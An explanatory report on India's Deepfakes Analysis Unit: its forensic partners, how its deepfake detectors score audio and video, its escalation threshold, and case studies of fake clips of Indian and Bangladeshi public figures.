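# The forensic partners and detection tools of India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

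## The unit and the partners it relies on

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) is an Indian verification service for audio and video. Members of the public who suspect that a recording was made with AI can forward it to the unit over WhatsApp, and the unit replies with an assessment of whether it is authentic or synthetic. The DAU belongs to the Trusted Information Alliance, formerly the Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of fact-checking, media and technology organisations.

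The unit depends on outsiders for much of its technical work. University researchers, companies and a non-profit supply its detectors (software that scores a media file for signs of AI generation or manipulation) and, in harder cases, an expert opinion. When the unit launched, Balkrishna, who edits fact checks at the India Today Group, described the worldwide pool of experts in this work as very limited, according to MediaNews4U's *MCA and Meta partner to unveil WhatsApp Tipline to curb Deepfakes* (2024). Because the unit is shared, each newsroom doesn't have to find its own specialists.

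### Origin and funding

LatestLY reported that ten organisations founded the alliance in March 2022. The founders included the fact-checkers Factly, Fact Crescendo and Newschecker, and Tattle, which builds software and datasets for studying harmful content. In February 2024 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced the helpline. Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) set out a plan for a central unit inside the alliance that would handle every incoming message and work with fact-checkers, industry partners and digital laboratories.

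The tipline opened on 25 March 2024. According to the schedule in ThePrint, voting in India's general election was to start 25 days later, on 19 April.

Meta supports the unit, and the DAU displays the company's logo on its website. Neither Meta's announcement nor the launch release gives an amount. MediaNews4U later wrongly called the unit "Meta's Deepfakes Analysis Unit", although the alliance set it up and runs it. Meta's support is relevant to judging the unit's independence because Meta owns the service that carries the tipline, and much of the misinformation in question travels over its platforms.

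Tattle wrote the tipline's software and published the source code. On its project page, the Misinformation Combat Alliance describes a dashboard where people analyse submissions together and an engine called Feluda that searches and clusters media files. In 2026, Tattle also organised the unit's records into a dataset for public release. One difficulty listed in Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026) is that detection tools can give contradictory results on the same material.

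Pamposh Raina, a former New York Times reporter, headed the unit at its launch and still headed it in December 2025. By then its parent body had been renamed the Trusted Information Alliance, and Rebelo, Alphonso and Chowdhury (2025) used the new name when they interviewed her for *How AI-Driven Deepfakes Are Fueling Disinformation Against India On X*. The alliance now presents the DAU as one of its initiatives, alongside a network for fact-checkers. Older reports and partner announcements use the alliance's earlier name.

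### What the tipline accepts

The tipline accepts audio notes and videos, but not still images. A bot guides users through a submission in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu and offers short videos on how to recognise synthetic media. For other Indian languages, the unit relies on its partner newsrooms to translate material and explain what is circulating in their regions.

Raina (2024) reports in *Year of elections* that the Deepfakes Analysis Unit received hundreds of unique files in its first months, most of them videos. She sorted the unit's findings into four categories, which the unit's *Who are we?* defines at greater length.

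An AI-generated recording is one made with AI to show an invented event, person or exchange, or to alter a recording of a real one. The term includes recordings that mislead nobody, such as a campaign greeting in a politician's cloned voice, made with the politician's consent and disclosed as cloned.

A deepfake is synthetic media about a living, dead or invented person. Early submissions to the unit included videos that put Bollywood actors' faces on politicians, or the reverse, and left the rest of the original footage unchanged.

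A cheapfake is made with simpler tools, by slowing footage down, speeding it up or cutting it together in a new order. It can include a little AI. During the 2024 election the unit saw many videos that put an AI voice over ordinary visuals, and Raina called these cheapfakes a pervasive strain of misinformation.

Manipulated media is the broadest category. It covers any edit, made with simple software or AI, that creates a false or potentially misleading story, for example by removing the sentence that gave a speech its context.

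These categories overlap, and the unit calls them living definitions. Its two accounts of them also differ. Raina reserves "deepfake" for harmful or misleading material, and points out that a subject may have agreed to an AI-generated clip. The website's definition has no test of harm or consent, so the consensual campaign greeting above would count as a deepfake under that definition but not under Raina's. A reader comparing two assessments should therefore give more weight to what the unit found in the file (a cloned voice, an altered mouth, a cut) than to the label.

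### Verification and fact-checking

Raina describes the unit's mandate as "to verify and not fact-check". The DAU assesses whether a person spoke the words in a recording or software produced them, while its partner newsrooms fact-check the claim being made. In August 2024 it had 12 such partners, including BOOM, The Quint, Factly and Vishvas News. The unit shares its analysis with them and includes their fact-checks in its replies to tipline users.

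In late 2025, BOOM used both ordinary reporting and detection tools to check several clips that appeared to show well-known journalists alleging that politicians of India's ruling coalition had sent money to a Pakistani party. For a clip of the journalist Ravish Kumar, it found the original broadcast, which showed that he had said nothing of the kind. This settled the Kumar case more firmly than a detector score could have. For clips of two other presenters, BOOM ran a detection tool itself and consulted the DAU, which ran the files through several audio and video detectors.

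The work of the Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) overlaps with that of newsrooms. The Quint describes its own fact-checking team as part of the DAU, and newsrooms often run detectors before or instead of asking the unit. As a result, two fact-checks of the same clip may rely on the same outside expert.

The unit's best-documented early case involved a recording that circulated soon after 18 May 2024. It was supposedly a phone call between Swati Maliwal, a member of parliament, and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee about an assault that Maliwal had reported. The DAU concluded that the audio was synthetic, and The Quint published the DAU's findings. BOOM investigated separately, and ThePrint carried its report as *Viral audio of phone conversation between Swati Maliwal & Dhruv Rathee*. Both the DAU and BOOM had sent the file to the same company, ConTrails AI, so treating the two reports as independent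 confirmations would count that company's opinion twice.

### Formal partners and borrowed tools

Raina explains that when the unit suspects AI in a file, it uses detectors from existing partnerships, detectors from exploratory partnerships, and some free tools. An assessment can therefore name a product whose maker is not a partner. The unit sends only files that pass a threshold in this first screening to its forensic and detection partners for expert analysis. The table shows what the public record supports for each organisation and what remains open.

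| Organisation | Kind | Documented link with the DAU | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConTrails AI | Commercial | Detection partner, mid-2024 | Current terms not established |
| Aurigin.ai | Commercial | Integration announced October 2025 | Active |
| Loccus.ai | Commercial | Tool the unit ran, mid-2024 | Part of Hiya |
| Hive | Commercial | Date and terms not established | Sells detection to business and government |
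| TrueMedia.org | Non-profit | Tool the unit ran, mid-2024 | Original service closed; project now at Georgetown University |
| Hany Farid and GetReal Security | Academic and commercial | Date and terms not established | Active |
| itisaar, IIT Jodhpur | Academic | Use by BOOM, a partner newsroom, mid-2024 | Institute now developing Saakshya |

ConTrails AI is the organization that can most clearly be called a partner of the DAU. It is a Bangalore startup with its own tools for detecting fake audio and video, and The Quint called it the DAU's "detection partner" in its report on the Maliwal recording. The company's analysts found patterns of voice cloning in both speakers. The report shows that the relationship existed within two months of the tipline's opening, but not whether it continues on the same terms.

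Aurigin.ai, which specialises in audio, joined later. Thomé announced in *Aurigin.ai joins forces with MCA India’s Deepfakes Analysis Unit to combat misinformation* that the unit had built the company's detection engine into its verification workflow, and Biometric Update covered the news in October 2025. The announcement is good evidence of a formal arrangement, but it comes from the supplier, so it does not reliably show how well the engine performs on the unit's material.

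In the Maliwal case, the DAU itself ran tools from Loccus.ai and TrueMedia.org. The unit also used Loccus.ai's voice detector on a video narrated in the style of the actor Amitabh Bachchan, and The Quint cited a TrueMedia result on the same video. The Quint did not call either organisation a partner, so the DAU could have had access through established partnerships, trials or free use.

Neither service exists in the form that the unit used in 2024. Hiya, an American company that screens phone calls for fraud, bought Loccus.ai that year. BOOM has since cited a Hiya voice detector, which gave the fake Ravish Kumar voice an authenticity score of 1 out of 100. TrueMedia.org shut down its original service in January 2025 and released its code for others to use. Georgetown University in Washington then took over the project, and the McCourt School of Public Policy's *TrueMedia finds new home at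 Georgetown’s McCourt School* said that researchers there would continue developing the platform. The project was still active in the summer of 2026, when Georgetown University updated its *Privacy Policy* (2026) for the service and the site was inviting people to request access to a beta version. An analyst repeating a 2024 TrueMedia check cannot assume that the Georgetown version would return the same score.

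The public evidence is thinner for the remaining three. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the most prominent researcher mentioned in connection with the unit. He also co-founded GetReal Security and was still its chief science officer in August 2026, when he spoke to Kravitz and Holmes (2026) in *Hany Farid on deepfakes, detection, and the law*. But Meta's announcement and the launch release mention academics and laboratories without naming him, Raina's 2024 article names no forensic partner, and The Quint's account of the Maliwal analysis doesn't mention him. His group may be a standing partner or may advise case by case. An assessment report crediting his team would confirm its involvement only in that file.

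Farid's university research is separate from his company's products. In *This Month in Generative AI*, Farid (2025) described technology from his company, GetReal, that analyses a live audio or video call to determine whether the other person is who the user thinks they are. But the DAU usually deals with finished clips that strangers have forwarded.

The evidence is clearer for itisaar, a deepfake detector from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur, and suggests that it is not one of the unit's partner tools. BOOM, a newsroom in the unit's network, ran itisaar in the Maliwal case and got a very confident finding of fakery, but The Quint's list of the DAU's tools does not include it. A newsroom's use of the tool does not amount to a partnership with the unit. Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that an Indian minister told parliament in July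 2026 that IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras had developed a detection framework called Saakshya. It is unclear whether Saakshya builds on itisaar.

Hive, an American supplier of detection software, has a similar gap in its record. It has announced an initial two-year contract to provide deepfake detection to the US intelligence community through the Defense Innovation Unit, part of the Department of Defense. The contract shows that Hive is a government supplier, but not what terms it has with the DAU. Hive is also missing from The Quint's list in the Maliwal case. Since Hive sells its detectors commercially, the DAU could use them without deeper collaboration.

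### ElevenLabs and the banned accounts

ElevenLabs is unusual among the organisations the unit works with because it sells the kind of synthetic speech that the others try to detect. It also offers a classifier that estimates whether a recording came from its own product. The DAU ran the Maliwal audio through this classifier and got a very high probability that the audio was made with ElevenLabs.

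ElevenLabs then told the DAU that it had identified the user who generated the Maliwal recording and had banned that account from its tools. The public has only the company's statement as evidence of how it traced the account. Raina wrote in August 2024 that the unit's escalations had led ElevenLabs to ban "a series of users" for spreading misinformation with synthetic voices, but she didn't say how many.

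Still, an identified account is a different kind of evidence from a detector's probability. ConTrails AI could report that the voices showed patterns of cloning, while ElevenLabs could connect the file to a customer and stop that customer from making another with its tools. ElevenLabs can do this only for speech from its own system, and a person who loses an account there can switch to another company's generator or to software that runs on a private computer.

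## What each partner's tools examine

ElevenLabs can trace its own customers, but with most suspect files the analyst has only the pictures and sound to examine. The detectors that the DAU and its partner newsrooms use are mostly trained classifiers, neural networks that learn statistical differences between real and fake files from many examples of each. A forensic expert such as Hany Farid also looks for a specific fault in the file that other people can check.

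### How a file becomes a score

The software first splits the file into still images and audio. A 20-second clip at 25 frames a second holds 500 images, and a detector may process all of them or only a sample. The software processes the audio separately, usually in short windows. Many video detectors then locate each face and analyze only that part of the image, so the rest of the frame does not affect the score.

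Next, the network converts each crop or audio window into a list of numbers, called features, that describe properties such as texture or noise. Farid (2022), in *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes*, describes one network that learned to find the faint seam where software had blended a synthetic face into a frame, and another that compared patches of an image for signs that they came from different cameras. The classifier then uses the features to calculate a score for each crop or window, usually between 0 and 1.

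Finally, the software pools these scores into a result for the whole file, and the pooling rule can decide the outcome. Suppose 60 of the 500 frames contain a synthetic mouth and the detector flags exactly those. *DF-Platter* (Narayan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a study from IIT Jodhpur, classed a video as fake only if the detector flagged more than half of its frames. By that rule, this clip would pass as real. Hive's technical guide, *Image and Video Detection*, recommends a much lower bar for deepfake video: a score of 0.5 on two consecutive frames, or on 5% of all frames. That rule would catch the clip, but it could also flag a genuine one in which a second of blur confused the detector.

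A score of 90% means a 90% chance that the file is fake only if 90 of every 100 files with that score turn out to be fake, which developers have to test on files whose origin they know. The way tools present scores can make them look like probabilities even when they fail this test. Hive's *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground* explains that the scores for competing answers always add up to 1, so 0.9 for "AI-generated" leaves 0.1 for the alternative. The software forces that sum even for a file unlike anything in its training data.

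The proportion of fakes among the files matters as well. Farid's review mentions a video detector that caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of real material. If 500 of 1,000 files are fake, such a detector flags 450 fakes and 25 real files, and about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only 50 are fake, it flags 45 fakes and about 48 real files, so more than half of its alarms are wrong. In general:

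share of flagged files that are fake = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here s is the detector's sensitivity (the share of fakes it catches), f is its false positive rate (the share of real files it flags) and p is the proportion of fakes in the collection. None of these numbers can be determined from a single score.

### TrueMedia.org

TrueMedia.org ran many detectors on one upload and showed the results together. Its page *How it works* promised results from "dozens of AI detectors", and its *FAQ* said that most of them came from technical partners. A TrueMedia.org result could therefore overlap with a result that an analyst had already obtained from a commercial supplier. The service sorted its detectors into four categories:

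- Face manipulation: signs that software had blended, swapped or reenacted a face.
- Generated AI: signs that an image came from a generator such as Midjourney, DALL-E or Stable Diffusion.
- Visual noise: variations in pixels and colour that generation or editing can leave behind.
- Audio: traces of manipulation or cloning in the sound.

A lip-sync deepfake alters the mouth in real footage, so it might score low under "Generated AI" because a camera recorded most of every frame. The category scores are therefore more informative than the overall result. The FAQ's term for an adverse result was a "suspicious verdict", which is a weaker claim than that the file is fake.

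In *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation*, Kim, who led TrueMedia.org's machine-learning team, describes the models that the organisation ran itself. The best of its own video models, GenConViT, analysed individual frames, and the team ran it on a sample of them to save time. It could not detect unnatural movement from one frame to the next, so the team added two models, FTCN and StyleFlow, that analyse sequences of frames. The final prediction came from a vote that took account of each model's confidence. One of the team's audio models transcribed the speech and used a language model to judge whether the words were coherent and factually plausible. A high score from that model is evidence about the content of the speech and gives little evidence of whether the voice is synthetic.

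Kim reports an accuracy above 90% on user-uploaded videos that the team had not used for training. Precision, the share of flagged files that were fake, was about 92%. Sensitivity, the share of fakes that the system flagged, was about 75%, so it missed about one fake in four. These are the developer's own figures, and they are consistent with each other only if fewer than about a third of the test videos were fake. Precision would differ in a collection with a different proportion of fakes.

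### Hive

Hive runs two visual models on each upload. One estimates whether a generator produced the whole image and, if so, which generator. The other detects deepfakes, which Hive defines as images in which AI has mapped one person's face onto another's. It scores every face in the image and returns only the highest score, so one altered face in a crowd is enough to raise the result. A genuine face that the model misclassifies can also raise it.

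Hive also scores audio for AI generation, according to its documentation. For video, it returns a timestamped prediction for each frame, so an analyst can review the seconds that scored high. When it announced its deepfake model, Hive said that many of its examples came from sources such as pornography, celebrity interviews and film clips.

For its two visual models, Hive suggests thresholds of 0.9 on any frame for a fully generated video and 0.5 for a deepfake. A score of 0.67 would fall below the first threshold and above the second, so readers of a fact-check that quotes "67%" need to know which model produced it. Hive tells customers to adjust both thresholds to their own material.

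Outside tests of Hive become outdated quickly. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, published an assessment of free and low-cost detectors, including Hive's public tool, Hive Moderation, based on tests in February 2024. GIJN warned that a tool's performance can vary over time. Hive has since added labels for newer generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3, so those tests don't show how well the current version works.

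### ConTrails AI and the investment video

The Quint's *Deepfake Viral as President, Sudha Murty, Fin Min Promoting Investment Platform* describes the use of two of these tools on the same video. In the two-minute video, the television anchor Rahul Kanwal appeared to discuss an investment scheme with India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, the author Sudha Murty and President Droupadi Murmu. The scheme "guaranteed" 70,000 rupees on an investment of 21,000. The Quint's journalists noticed that mouths did not match the words and that speech sometimes continued when nobody on screen was talking. They ran the video through Hive in segments and sent the full video to ConTrails AI.

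| Segment | Hive | ConTrails AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kanwal and Sitharaman | Audio 99%, visuals 67% | Lip-sync and voice clone |
| Murty | Overall 99.9%, audio 99% | Lip-sync and voice clone |
| Murmu | Low score, inconclusive | Lip-sync and voice clone |

ConTrails AI gave separate findings for the audio and the video and called both fake. It also supplied a note in which an expert reported "clear signs of AI Manipulation" and named the techniques used on each speaker. A newsroom can explain a named technique to readers more easily than a percentage. But the passages that The Quint quotes don't identify the frames or sounds behind the conclusion, so readers have to trust the company's judgement.

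Hive and ConTrails AI gave different results for the segment showing President Murmu, possibly because Hive's deepfake model targets swapped faces, whereas a lip-sync deepfake keeps the speaker's own face and changes only the mouth. The Quint used a reverse image search to trace the footage to Murmu's address on the eve of Republic Day in 2023. She never mentions an investment platform in the full 43-minute recording on her official YouTube channel. The article's claim that two tools "conclusively" found manipulation is therefore too strong for this segment, where the evidence comes from ConTrails AI and the original footage.

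The result supports ConTrails AI's finding in this case, but one correct answer on a fake with visible faults is not enough to estimate how often the company misses fakes or flags genuine videos.

### IIT Jodhpur

BOOM's check of the Maliwal call shows that itisaar accepts audio and returns a confidence figure. It does not show which features the tool measures. The institute's published research on video is much more detailed, but it covers other software, so its results do not measure itisaar's accuracy.

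Narayan and colleagues built DF-Platter because existing collections of deepfakes mostly showed single faces in high resolution. DF-Platter has 133,260 videos of about 20 seconds each, nearly all fake, showing people of Indian ethnicity. Some show two to five people, two or three of whom have swapped faces. The team made the low-resolution fakes from low-resolution footage because shrinking a finished high-resolution fake leaves different traces. When 28 people with experience in computer vision judged a sample of clips, they were right about 60% of the time.

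The team then trained six published detectors on high-resolution videos and tested them on low-resolution ones. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real item, so guessing gets 0.5. On clips of one person, the best detector was Capsule, whose AUC fell from 0.83 at high resolution to 0.64 at low resolution. On one set of multi-face videos, Capsule's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.56, and most of the other detectors were close to 0.5 even at high resolution.

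Accuracy figures from the same tests can give the opposite impression. On that multi-face set, the XceptionNet detector classified 80% of the high-resolution videos correctly and 90% of the low-resolution ones, although its AUC fell from 0.56 to 0.53. Nine in ten videos in the set were fake, so a program that labelled every video fake would also have scored 90%. A supplier's accuracy claim is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test files was real.

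Other researchers now use DF-Platter to test their models. *Do DeepFake Attribution Models Generalize?* (2025) used it among several datasets to evaluate detection models and models that identify the method behind a fake. DF-Platter's fakes are face swaps, so it is of little use for testing whether a model can detect altered mouths or cloned speech.

*DeePhyNet* (Thakral, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) deals with videos that have been run through several deepfake programs in turn, each of which may leave its own traces. The system first separates real videos from fake ones, then identifies the program that made the fake, and finally predicts the order in which several programs were applied. The paper reports that the system beat earlier methods across the three tasks on the researchers' own collection of 8,960 deepfake videos. With a reliable tool of this kind, an analyst could describe how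 a file was made as well as whether it is fake.

### Expert forensics and Hany Farid

In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid explained that in court he names the artifact he looked for and shows that it is there, rather than saying a recording is fake "because the computer told me so". His company, GetReal, says it chooses traces that it expects to be able to measure even after someone has compressed or resized the file.

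One of his group's techniques suits lip-sync deepfakes especially well. Speakers must close their lips to make the sounds M, B and P, and touch their upper teeth to their lower lip for F and V. The analyst uses speech-to-text software to find when these sounds occur, then examines the mouth in the matching frames. Anyone can see the fault if the lips are open during the "m" of "mother". Lip-sync software does not explicitly model each pairing of sound and mouth shape, and it gets some of them wrong, according to Farid's review. Finding the sounds is fairly easy to automate, but measuring the mouth precisely is not, so the method works best with a person's help. A single mismatch is weak evidence if the sound and picture are out of sync throughout, as they can be in a genuine but badly encoded video.

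Analysts can also compare the ears in a video with photographs of the supposed speaker, because a face swap usually replaces only the area between the eyebrows and chin and leaves the ears of the person originally filmed. In a lip-sync deepfake the ears are the speaker's own, but they may not move with the jaw as they should, because the jaw's movements have been changed to match different audio.

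An analyst can also compare the clip with its source footage, as The Quint did with Murmu's address. Lip-sync software starts from real video, so clothing, background and gestures should match the original while the mouth and words differ. The two videos may not match frame by frame, because one method that Farid describes changes the timing of the original footage so that the head stays still during pauses in the new speech. The analyst should therefore compare poses and gestures rather than rely on matching timestamps.

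Checks for specific flaws can become obsolete. Early face swaps blinked about 3.4 times a minute, compared with 34 for people in interview videos, until newer software corrected the fault. Changes too small to see can fool classifiers. Farid and a colleague made such changes to a synthetic profile picture, and a detector that had rated it 87% fake then rated it 99% real. Farid warns that video classifiers are also vulnerable to similar attacks.

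Expert work is also slow. In his August 2026 interview with the law firm Nixon Peabody, Farid described a battery of tests based on geometry, physics, statistics and biometrics. He said that with a little time his team could "almost always" reach an answer, but he gave no error rate. He also ruled out checking everything that people upload. Courts and some newsrooms can wait for such an analysis.

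### Video that misleads detectors

Heavy editing can make genuine video look suspicious. TrueMedia.org warned in its FAQ that many quick cuts could trigger a suspicious verdict, because its detectors looked for discontinuities. It also said results were less reliable for short-form videos made from several clips, such as Instagram Reels. An analyst can reduce the problem by testing each continuous shot separately, but very short shots leave less to examine. The blink test needed about 30 seconds of video, and an analyst can't check for closed lips in a shot where the speaker makes no M, B or P sound.

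Captions and graphics cause similar trouble. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* describes a case in which experts had to explain that suspicious features were ordinary editing overlays. This is particularly relevant to clips that imitate television news, with its logos and scrolling text. The evidence comes from people who interpret detector results, while the warning about quick cuts came from a supplier.

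Compression can make detectors flag genuine files or miss fakes. Kim found that it led TrueMedia.org's models to flag more genuine files, while low resolution hid the fine details that reveal a fake. Narayan and colleagues' experiments on detectors that TrueMedia.org did not build support the finding about low resolution. An analyst should look for the earliest and sharpest copy of a clip before running any tool.

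Many detectors also depend on finding a face. *Believe It or Not*, an article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, explains that this suited older deepfakes, in which a person typically faced the camera, but that newer generators can create a whole scene without original footage. Kim likewise calls for models that can assess any part of a frame. Hive already offers a separate model for fully generated video. If an analyst runs only a face-based detector on a generated video of a flood or explosion, a low score may simply mean that there was no face to examine.

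## From a tipline message to a published verdict

No single detector is reliable enough to settle a case, so the DAU looks for agreement among several before it calls in outside experts. In August 2024, Raina described how a file moves through the unit:

1. A member of the public sends an audio note or video to the tipline.
2. The unit's staff review it.
3. If they suspect that AI produced any part of it, they run several detectors.
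4. If at least three tools indicate AI manipulation, the unit escalates the file to its forensic and detection partners.
5. When the partners' analysis arrives, the unit writes an assessment report, publishes it on its website and sends it to the person who submitted the file.

After three positive results, the unit consults an expert before reaching a verdict. The file can still turn out to be genuine, since the unit's reports identify content as either synthetic or authentic.

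### Gaps in the public account

Raina does not say how many tools the unit runs, so three positive results could mean that all the tools agreed or that most of them found nothing.

She also gives no minimum score for a positive result. The DAU's analysis of a fake video of Sheikh Hasina, Bangladesh's former prime minister, found a 31% chance that the picture was real. Deccan Chronicle's *Fact Check* called this a "moderately high likelihood" of alteration. If the other 69% is the score for fakery, the result would be positive with a cut-off of 50% but not with one of 90%.

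She also doesn't explain what happens to a suspicious file that gets only one or two positives. The unit might close the case, tell the user that the result is inconclusive, or ask a partner anyway. Newsrooms in its network do encounter such files. The Quint, for example, checked a clip that used Al Jazeera footage to allege Indian involvement in the killing of Sharif Osman Hadi, a Bangladeshi activist. It first found the full Al Jazeera report, which covered protesters' allegations without endorsing any claim of Indian involvement. It then ran the clip through two detectors. Hiya's voice detector gave the audio an authenticity score of 26 out of 100, but Hive's public tool found no AI-generated elements. Those two results alone would not have met the DAU's threshold.

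One reason to keep some of these details private is that a forger who knew the tools and cut-offs could test a fake against them before releasing it. Similarly, TrueMedia.org explained in its *FAQ* that it did not share its database of deepfakes because it wanted to keep the material from bad actors. But the Deepfakes Analysis Unit lists transparency about its "processes and methodologies" among its principles. It could publish how many tools it ran on each file and how many came back positive without giving forgers much help.

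### Changes since 2024

Later accounts also show the DAU using detectors first and then consulting experts. In the Hasina case, it ran its tools and then spoke to ConTrails AI, whose experts pointed out that the lips shook unnaturally while the audio was silent. In October 2025, Thomé quoted Raina describing a workflow of detection tools and human analysis, with no mention of a threshold. Raina was commenting for a supplier's announcement, so the omission is poor evidence that the unit had dropped the threshold rule.

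The unit's tools changed in 2025, when it gained Aurigin.ai's audio engine and lost TrueMedia.org's online detector. *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025) had announced the detector's closure. In October of that year, Biometric Update reported that the unit's website listed six detection and forensics partners. The error rates of a requirement for three positives change when the tools behind it change.

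### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the unit runs five tools on every suspicious file and escalates when at least three flag it. Suppose also that the tools err independently, meaning a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely. The rates below are illustrative round numbers and do not describe any tool the DAU uses.

If each tool flags a given kind of file with probability q, the chance that at least three of the five flag it is:

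10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The three terms are the probabilities for exactly three, exactly four and all five tools. There are ten ways to pick three tools out of five and five ways to pick four. If each tool wrongly flags 10% of genuine files, the sum is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.9%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for three or ten tools.

| Each tool alone | 3 of 3 must flag | At least 3 of 5 | At least 3 of 10 |
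|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 10% of real files | 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.0% |
| Flags 80% of fakes | 51% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| Flags 40% of fakes | 6% | 32% | 83% |

With five tools, the threshold catches more fakes than a single tool would if each tool detects more than half of all fakes, and fewer if each detects less than half. If 500 of 1,000 suspicious files were fake, tools with 80% sensitivity would send about 471 fakes and 4 genuine files to the partners. Tools with 40% sensitivity would send only about 159 fakes, leaving the other 341 below the threshold. Where the tools are weak, as they often are with cloned voices, a file with one or two positive results may well be fake.

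Human review comes before these steps. If reviewers flagged nine in ten fakes as suspicious, and the better tools then caught 94% of those, about 85% of all fakes would reach an expert.

A false-positive rate of 10% may be optimistic for free tools. *Benchmarking and Cross-Platform Evaluation of Public Deepfake Detection Models* describes a test of more than ten public detectors on 20 viral clips, half of them authentic. The detectors often disagreed, and false positives were frequent. The test is too small to give a precise rate, since one mistake on ten authentic clips changes a detector's false-positive rate by ten percentage points. If the true rate were 30%, about 16% of authentic files would still be flagged by at least three out of five independent tools.

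### When tools make the same mistakes

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the tools err independently. If all five always erred on the same files, they would perform no better than one tool, with a false-positive rate of 10% and sensitivity of 80% or 40%. If two of the five ran the same model, the false-positive rate would be about 2.8% instead of 0.9%. If three did, it would be back at 10%, because that model would supply all three positives needed and the other two tools could not reach three without it.

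Detectors from separate companies can make overlapping errors if they are trained on the same public collection. A fake from a newer generator may be unfamiliar to all of them. *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) criticises commonly used training collections for relying on low-quality and outdated deepfake generators. Detectors can also share errors on genuine files: if the real speech in a popular collection is mostly clean studio sound, several may flag a genuine but noisy phone recording as fake.

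*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collects video, audio and images that users of social media and TrueMedia.org flagged as possibly manipulated in 2024. The collection is smaller than those that researchers generate, but more varied and closer to what a tipline receives. Running all the DAU's tools on a collection like this would show how often they fail on the same items, which matters as much to the three-tool threshold as the accuracy of each tool.

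Aggregators such as TrueMedia.org use other firms' detectors. *Deepfake detection*, an entry in There's AI For That, a directory of AI products, lists Hive among TrueMedia.org's partners, so an analyst who ran a file through both Hive and TrueMedia.org may have counted the same Hive model twice. The entry does not show which models processed a particular file, so the analyst would have to ask the supplier whether the results overlap.

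It also makes sense to count an aggregator as one tool and leave out any supplier whose model it already includes. Counting each of its detectors separately would be a mistake, because if it ran 24 independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 10%, about 44% of genuine files would get at least three flags.

### The Amitabh Bachchan narration

Tools can agree on most of a file, as in The Quint's *Fact-Check* on a video supposedly narrated by Amitabh Bachchan. The narrator talks about Indian society over a series of images, and people shared the video as the actor's appeal for Hindus to unite.

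The Quint sent the video to ConTrails AI, whose tool reported manipulated audio and produced a graph with consistently high values. TrueMedia.org's tool found "substantial evidence" that AI had generated the sound. The DAU ran Loccus.ai's voice detector, which gave strong indications of AI for the first 30 seconds but leaned towards authentic speech for the last 10.

The change may have occurred because an editor added genuine speech at the end, because music covered the traces that the model detects, or because the model had too little audio to analyze. Rakesh Dubbudu, who founded the DAU partner Factly, says in *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* that existing detectors cannot conclusively prove that a clip of less than 10 seconds is synthetic. Aurigin.ai advertises a minimum of three seconds, according to Biometric Update, but a recording that short may not be enough for a reliable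 result.

An analyst could test this by cutting the first 30 seconds into three 10-second pieces and running each one separately. If those scores also drop, the sample length is the likely cause. If they stay high, something in the last passage is different, and the analyst should listen for music, a change of speaker or a cut.

The published results support the conclusion that software very probably produced the voice in at least the first 30 seconds. They do not establish that the whole narration is synthetic. The lower score at the end does not show that Bachchan spoke those words, since a human impressionist could have recorded them.

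The Quint also investigated where the video came from. Its journalists searched Bachchan's X and Facebook accounts and his Tumblr blog, and found neither the video nor similar work. This is weak evidence on its own, since actors do not announce every job. The video also carried the watermark "Appu Patel BJP", which led the journalists to a Facebook page with many edited videos that had the same watermark, a similar style, and a message supporting the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party. They did not find this video there, and anyone can copy a watermark. Still, the page is evidence of a plausible origin unconnected to Bachchan, which a detector score could not have provided.

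### When sound and picture give different results

Many of the unit's cases combine real footage with a new voice, so a single label for the whole file can mislead. ConTrails AI analysed two such clips for The Quint, a member of the DAU's network. These analyses are not DAU assessment reports, although the DAU also checked one of the clips itself.

The Quint's *This Video of Sudha Murthy Promoting an Investment App Is AI Generated* examines a clip in which Sudha Murty, sitting beside her husband, promises that 21,000 rupees invested in an app will grow by 5,000 rupees a month. ConTrails AI concluded that her voice appeared to be AI-generated and identified the technique as retrieval-based voice conversion, which turns a recording of one person's voice into another's. It also reported that the resolution of the frames was too low for a reliable result.

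The result for the picture was unreliable, so it doesn't show whether anyone altered the picture. The Quint used a reverse image search to find the original video, which the business news site Moneycontrol had posted on 7 July 2023. In it, Murty talks about life with a successful husband and never mentions an investment app. The evidence supports The Quint's finding that someone laid fake audio over an existing video, but not the headline's claim that the video itself is AI-generated. An analyst would have to compare the clip with the sharper Moneycontrol footage to find out whether software had also changed her mouth.

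The second clip appeared about a month after Muhammad Yunus became head of Bangladesh's interim government in August 2024. In it, Yunus seems to announce his resignation and dismiss the army chief. The Quint's *No, Muhammad Yunus Did Not Announce Resignation as Bangladesh Chief* presents the newsroom's own results alongside the DAU's. The DAU consulted outside experts from the Global Deepfake Detection System (GODDS) at Northwestern University and the DeFake project at the Rochester Institute of Technology.

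| Tool or team | Who used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrueMedia.org | The Quint | Manipulated audio and face |
| ConTrails AI | The Quint | AI-generated voice; lips did not match it |
| Loccus.ai | DAU | High probability of AI-generated audio |
| Hive | DAU | Manipulated audio; nothing found in the picture |
| ElevenLabs classifier | DAU | Very unlikely to be ElevenLabs audio |
| GODDS | DAU | 14 of 22 models favoured fake; sound misaligned |
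| DeFake | DAU | "Cheapfake with generated audio" |

The results for the voice agree well. ElevenLabs' classifier tests only for audio made with the company's own product, so its result is not evidence that the voice was real. The company also told the DAU it could not confirm that AI had generated the audio.

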